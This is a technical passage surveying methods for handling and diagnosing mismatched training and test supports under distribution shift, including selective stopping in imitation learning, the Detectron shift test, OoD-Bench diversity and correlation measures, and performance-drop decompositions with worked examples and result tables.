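A robot or game player makes a series of decisions, and one wrong action can lead to situations absent from the training data. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, where a model copies an expert's actions. The model has the expert's states and actions from the training environment but only the expert's states from the test environment. It must stop only rarely in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

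The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with the policies that reproduce all the training demonstrations. It runs one of them and uses a few others as validators, stopping as soon as a validator would choose a different action. If the policies are stochastic, it adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total passes a limit. If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the number of examples needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth if the total cost of a run and the complexity of the policy class stay fixed.

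In the experiments, the expert took over whenever the policy stopped. The measure of success was how much of the gap between the expert and the policy without stopping this closed:

| Task | Change at test time | Gap closed | Training episodes with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
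| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Handing over at the first step of every test episode would close the whole gap, so these figures don't measure how much of the task the policy completed itself. The choice of validators clearly mattered in Pendulum. With stops in 5% of training episodes, SeqRejectron left 0.2% of the gap, and randomly chosen validators left 27%. In the other four tasks, random validators and a simple vote among policies did about as well as SeqRejectron.

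Validators also have to disagree with the policy in unfamiliar states. In BipedalWalker, validators that were near-copies of the policy closed only 16% of the gap, compared with 51% for validators trained to disagree with it on the test trajectories. After a single shove at the start of an episode, SeqRejectron closed none of the gap, because the later states resembled those in training. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that expert trajectories from the test environment may not exist before deployment, and that a large shift can make the policy stop in nearly every episode.

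## Telling from samples which case applies

Reweighting, splitting the test data and abstaining suit different relations between the training and test supports, so a practitioner has to find out which relation holds. The practitioner usually has to judge this from a training sample, some test inputs and perhaps a few test labels.

### What a finite sample can show

Suppose a region has a training probability of 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 training examples contains nothing from it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The sample then looks the same as it would if the region lay outside the training support. The difference still matters when deciding whether to collect more data, because a million more training examples would include about 1,000 from the region if its probability is 0.1%, but none if it is zero.

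The problem is worse when a learner can't assume that similar inputs have similar coverage. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, with |X| possible inputs, it takes at least on the order of √|X| examples to tell identical distributions from distributions with disjoint supports. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and the learner has 100 examples from each distribution. Even if the distributions are identical, the two samples have only about a 1% chance of sharing an input. Samples from distributions with disjoint supports never share one, so the learner almost always can't tell which case applies.

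A two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. With enough data, it would reject that hypothesis for all five rows of the first table, including exact match, where only the proportions differ. Fang and colleagues therefore say that such tests are not good at detecting a change of support once the distribution has changed.

Sometimes a learner doesn't need to know the exact support. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* considers a learner that chooses from a finite list of rules, with a training distribution that gives every input positive probability. One sample size is then enough for any test distribution, because the sample only has to include, for each pair of rules, an input on which they disagree. With ten rules, there are 45 pairs. If every pair disagrees on at least 0.1% of training inputs, about 6,800 examples will include a disagreement for every pair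 with at least 95% probability. But the learner has to know the 0.1% figure in advance.

Some questions can't be answered without test outcomes, however large the sample. *Learning to Test* (2026) studies how to detect instability in a system when the data show how it behaves under baseline conditions but only describe the new conditions. If too many of the new conditions lie outside the baseline support, a stable and an unstable system can produce exactly the same data. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then detects the unstable system at most 5% of the time, unless some assumption links the two sets of conditions.

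### One-class models

Generalized importance weighting splits its validation set with a one-class model, which scores how well an input fits the training inputs. The share of test inputs that score above a threshold estimates c. Fitting a second one-class model to the test inputs and scoring the training inputs with it gives a similar estimate of the surplus part. Together, the two estimates suggest which case applies.

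Both depend on the threshold. If it accepts 95% of new training inputs, it will reject about 5% of test inputs even when nothing has shifted, so only rejections beyond that are evidence of an uncovered part. A region with few training inputs can also be mistaken for one that training doesn't cover. In the earlier example, 1% of training inputs and half of test inputs fall in (1,2]. A threshold that rejects the least typical 1% of training inputs could reject that whole interval and give an estimate of 1/2 for c, when the true value is 1.

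A one-class model can also accept inputs that the training distribution never produces. In an example from *Local Support Learning* (2026), half of the training inputs are uniform on [−3,−2] and half on [2,3]. A single bell curve fitted to these inputs peaks at 0, between the two groups, so any threshold that accepts both groups also accepts every test input on [−1,1], even with unlimited training data.

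Adding examples of unfamiliar inputs may not solve this. In another of the paper's examples, any cut-off between 1 and 2 perfectly separates the training inputs from the reference inputs, but it also accepts all of [−10,0], where there are no training inputs. Spreading reference inputs uniformly over the space helps, but may require a great many in high dimensions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have disjoint supports, because infinitely many such problems fit any finite sample.

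### Classifiers that separate training from test inputs

A domain classifier, like the one in adversarial training, needs only unlabelled inputs from both distributions. If it outputs the probability that an input came from the test data, and the two samples are equally large, its ideal output is 1 on the uncovered part, 0 on the surplus part and between 0 and 1 on the covered part.

The classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the case. Ye and colleagues prove that it can't exceed

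1/2 · ∫ max(p_tr, p_te)

in the limit of unlimited data. For the intervals in the first table, this is 75% for wider training, wider test and partial overlap alike. For the thin-coverage example, where the supports match exactly, it is 74.5%.

The classifier's individual outputs are more informative. In the partial-overlap row, the ideal outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1 on the three unit intervals. In the thin-coverage example, they are about 0.34 on [0,1] and 0.98 on (1,2]. A classifier trained on a modest sample can't reliably distinguish 0.98 from 1. A flexible network can also memorise which sample each input came from, so its outputs mean little except on held-out inputs. The classifier may also rely on differences unrelated to the labels, as the attempt to split ImageNet's shifted images showed.

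### A test based on disagreement

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, test for shifts that could make a particular model unreliable. Their method, the Detectron, builds on Rejectron. It requires a trained classifier, labelled training data and a small sample of unlabelled test inputs, and it returns a yes-or-no answer:

1. Draw unseen inputs from the training distribution, as many as there are test inputs.
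2. Train a new classifier that fits the training data but disagrees with the original on as many of these inputs as possible.
3. Remove the inputs on which the two disagree and repeat step 2 on the rest, for up to five classifiers.
4. Record the share of inputs removed, and repeat the whole procedure 100 times with different inputs.
5. Do the same once with the test inputs, and raise an alarm if the share removed exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

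When there are more than two classes, the loss on each input in step 2 encourages disagreement by taking the cross-entropy against an equal mixture of all labels except the original one. Each of the m inputs has weight 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than fitting one more training example. A second version compares the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions instead of counting disagreements.

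The table shows how often tests with a 5% false-alarm rate detected three real shifts: a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and heart-disease records from different health systems. The last column gives the best result among six other baselines:

| Data | Test inputs | Detectron, uncertainty version | Domain classifier | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
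| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 3% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 92% | 4% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 11% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 100% | 59% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 100% | 98% | 66% |

The Detectron's lead over the best baseline was larger with 10 test inputs than with 50 on the tissue slides and heart records, but larger with 50 on CIFAR-10.1. On the heart records, the domain classifier matched the Detectron at about 40 inputs. All three shifts reduced accuracy substantially, so these results don't show how often the Detectron raises no alarm when a shift is harmless.

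Thin coverage can also leave classifiers enough freedom to disagree, so an alarm isn't evidence of an uncovered part. Conversely, in the earlier example where the labelling rule is an interval and the training labels are 1 from 0.5 to 1.5, all rules that fit the training data agree on (2,3], so an ideal version of the test would raise no alarm even though half of the test inputs are uncovered.

Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the Detectron can miss harmful shifts if the type of model is poorly suited to the problem. If training in step 2 goes on too long, the new classifiers disagree on nearly everything in both samples, and the difference disappears. Without test labels, the method also can't detect a change in the labelling rule.

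### Diversity shift and correlation shift

OoD-Bench, by Ye and colleagues, measures two kinds of shift in benchmark datasets. It considers features z that don't determine the label, such as the background of a photograph. Let S be the set of feature values that only one of the two distributions can produce, and T the set that both can produce. The measures are

D_div = 1/2 · ∫ over S of |p_tr(z) − p_te(z)|

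D_cor = 1/2 · ∫ over T of √(p_tr(z) p_te(z)) · Σ_y |p_tr(y|z) − p_te(y|z)|

D_div and D_cor both lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, if the two animals are equally common, the probability of "cat" given an indoor background falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so D_cor is 0.8. D_div is 0 because both backgrounds occur in both distributions.

The definitions assume that the features that determine the label have the same support in the training and test distributions. A new subclass, such as lions among the large carnivores, can violate that assumption, so the theory covers only part of the support problem.

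To estimate the measures, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples using eight learned features and the label. They estimate the training and test densities of the features by placing a small bell curve on each example, then sample 10,000 points. A point counts towards diversity shift if either density is below 10⁻¹², and towards correlation shift if both are above 0.0005. Points whose lower density falls between these limits count towards neither, so the estimates can leave out thinly covered regions.

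The estimates for some of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Change between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons or sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | style of picture | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Coloured MNIST | link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | re-collected test images | 0.01 | 0.49 |
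| CelebA | link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | link between background and object | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The estimates were as expected in a controlled test on coloured digits. As the link between colour and digit at test time approached the one in training, estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0. When the test digits were mostly a new colour, estimated diversity shift was 0.93.

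The estimates are less reliable on real images. The estimate for Camelyon17 was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the maximum is 1. With a different network, estimates for one PACS domain ranged from 0.69 to 2.68 across five splits of the data. The high correlation shift for ImageNet-V2 may also be partly noise, because the dataset has only ten images per class and the method has to estimate an eight-dimensional density for each class. ImageNet-V2's low diversity shift also conflicts with the results of the domain classifier of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which marked about 80% of the dataset as out-of-support.

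Ye and colleagues then compared ordinary training with 15 algorithms designed for shifted data. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset on which it beat ordinary training by more than ordinary training's standard error, and lost a point for each on which it did worse by more than that. No algorithm had a positive total for both kinds of shift. Three had one on the four datasets dominated by diversity shift, two had one on the three dominated by correlation shift, and ten had one on neither group. Domain-adversarial training scored −2 on the first group and −3 on the second.

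The apparent successes are modest. Two of the three algorithms that came out ahead under diversity shift had lower average accuracy (69.7% and 70.4%) than ordinary training (70.5%). Both successes under correlation shift came entirely from Coloured MNIST, an artificial dataset. The results are better evidence for testing algorithms on both kinds of shift than for choosing an algorithm from the estimates.

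Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, apply the idea of diversity shift to tabular data. They held out compact regions from the interior of 40 regression datasets as test data. An additive model built from smooth functions of single features and feature pairs lost less accuracy on these regions than LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method (p = 0.006). This fits the earlier argument that additive structure helps with new combinations of familiar values. But the held-out regions lie inside the range of the data, so the result doesn't show how either model behaves outside that range.

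### Dividing a drop in performance

With labelled test data, one can also ask how much of a model's extra error comes from each kind of change. DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition, does this with a shared distribution S over inputs that are common in both domains. It comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let r_tr(x) and r_te(x) be the model's average loss at input x with training and test labels. The test risk minus the training risk is the sum of three terms:

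- E_S[r_tr] − E_tr[r_tr], from harder inputs that training often includes becoming more common
- E_S[r_te − r_tr], from a change in the relation between inputs and labels
- E_te[r_te] − E_S[r_te], from inputs that are rare or absent in training

In the partial-overlap example, the shared distribution is uniform on [1,2]. Suppose the training loss is 0.1 on [0,1) and 0.2 on [1,2], and the test loss is 0.3 on [1,2] and 0.7 on (2,3]. The risk rises from 0.15 to 0.5. The three terms account for 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 of this 0.35 increase. Reweighting could address the first part, while the second requires new labels on familiar inputs and the third requires data from beyond 2.

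The third term doesn't distinguish thin coverage from missing coverage. It also can't show whether the labels beyond 2 follow a new rule or the model extrapolated the old one badly. If the supports are disjoint, there is no shared distribution, so the decomposition can't be used.

### Measuring shift by pairing inputs

The usual measure of label shift is the average difference between the two labelling rules over one domain's inputs. It is undefined when the other domain lacks some of those inputs. In the partial-overlap row, even if the rules agree on [1,2], the average over test inputs could be anything from 0 to 1/2 for yes-or-no labels. Chen and Xia's pairing method avoids this problem because it never requires a training label at an uncovered input.

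Their pairing γ minimises

E_γ[distance between paired inputs] + β · H(γ)

where H measures how far the pairing departs from a random one and any positive β makes the best pairing unique. The minimum, S_in, is the input shift. The label shift, S_lab, is the average Wasserstein distance between the label distributions of paired inputs. Then for a model h,

R_te(h) ≤ R_tr(h) + L_h L′ · S_in + L · S_lab

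The constant L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with the input. L limits how fast the loss changes with the label, and L′ limits how fast it changes with the prediction. For absolute error, both L and L′ are 1. For cross-entropy with predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, L is about 4.6 and L′ is 100, which can make the bound very loose.

In the partial-overlap example with labels x² and the ordinary line 2x − 2/3, the average absolute error is about 0.26 in training and 1.13 at test time. With β close to 0, S_in is 1 and S_lab is 3, so the bound is 0.26 + 2 + 3 = 5.26. S_lab is large even though the labelling rule hasn't changed, because it depends on differences between the labels of paired inputs and so also includes ordinary label variation between inputs.

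Estimating the input shift from samples is difficult in many dimensions, because even two samples from the same distribution can be far apart. The distance between them shrinks only as N^(−1/d) with N examples and d features, so with 20 features, halving it takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia therefore split each sample in half, measure the distance between the two halves, and use it to correct the distance between domains. Their estimate of label shift compares the individual labels of paired examples, so random noise in the labels can inflate it.

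In 2025, Chen and Xia trained a model on the largest enzyme family to predict enzyme stability, then tested it on 179 other families. The estimated bounds were close to the actual errors. The 2026 version used 60 families for training and 120 for testing, with a similar result. On Coloured MNIST, the bound followed the test error well during training. On PACS, it was much looser but still followed the trend within each run.

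Chen and Xia also compared their bound with the earlier one on synthetic data, where theirs was tighter as the shift grew. The inputs were drawn from bell curves with different centres, so the supports strictly matched and the experiment didn't test the mismatch that motivated the method. The bound also requires labelled test data, which one could use to estimate the test error directly. It is therefore mainly useful for suggesting why a model fails.

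### Choosing a method

If the evidence is unclear but some labelled test data are available, Fang and colleagues consider generalized weighting safer than ordinary reweighting, because its objective is valid in all four cases. The signs in the table below come from samples and don't prove which case applies, and thin coverage can produce the same signs as missing coverage. The signs concern only inputs, so detecting a change in the pair support also requires test labels.

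| Case | Signs in the samples | Valid methods | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Every group of inputs occurs in both samples | Reweighting; ordinary training if the model can represent the true rule | Unlabelled test inputs under covariate shift; some test labels under joint shift |
| Wider training | Some training inputs have no similar test inputs | Reweighting, with weight zero on the surplus part | Same as for exact match |
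| Wider test | Some test inputs have no similar training inputs | Generalized weighting; extrapolation; abstention | Labels from the uncovered part, a justified structural assumption, or unlabelled test inputs for abstention |
| Partial overlap | Both samples contain inputs unlike any in the other | Generalized weighting; double weighting with uncertain predictions on the uncovered part; extrapolation; abstention | Same as for wider test, plus density ratios on the covered part for the weighting methods |
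| Disjoint | No similar inputs in the two samples | Training on test labels; extrapolation or pre-training; abstention | Test labels, a justified structural assumption, or relevant earlier data |
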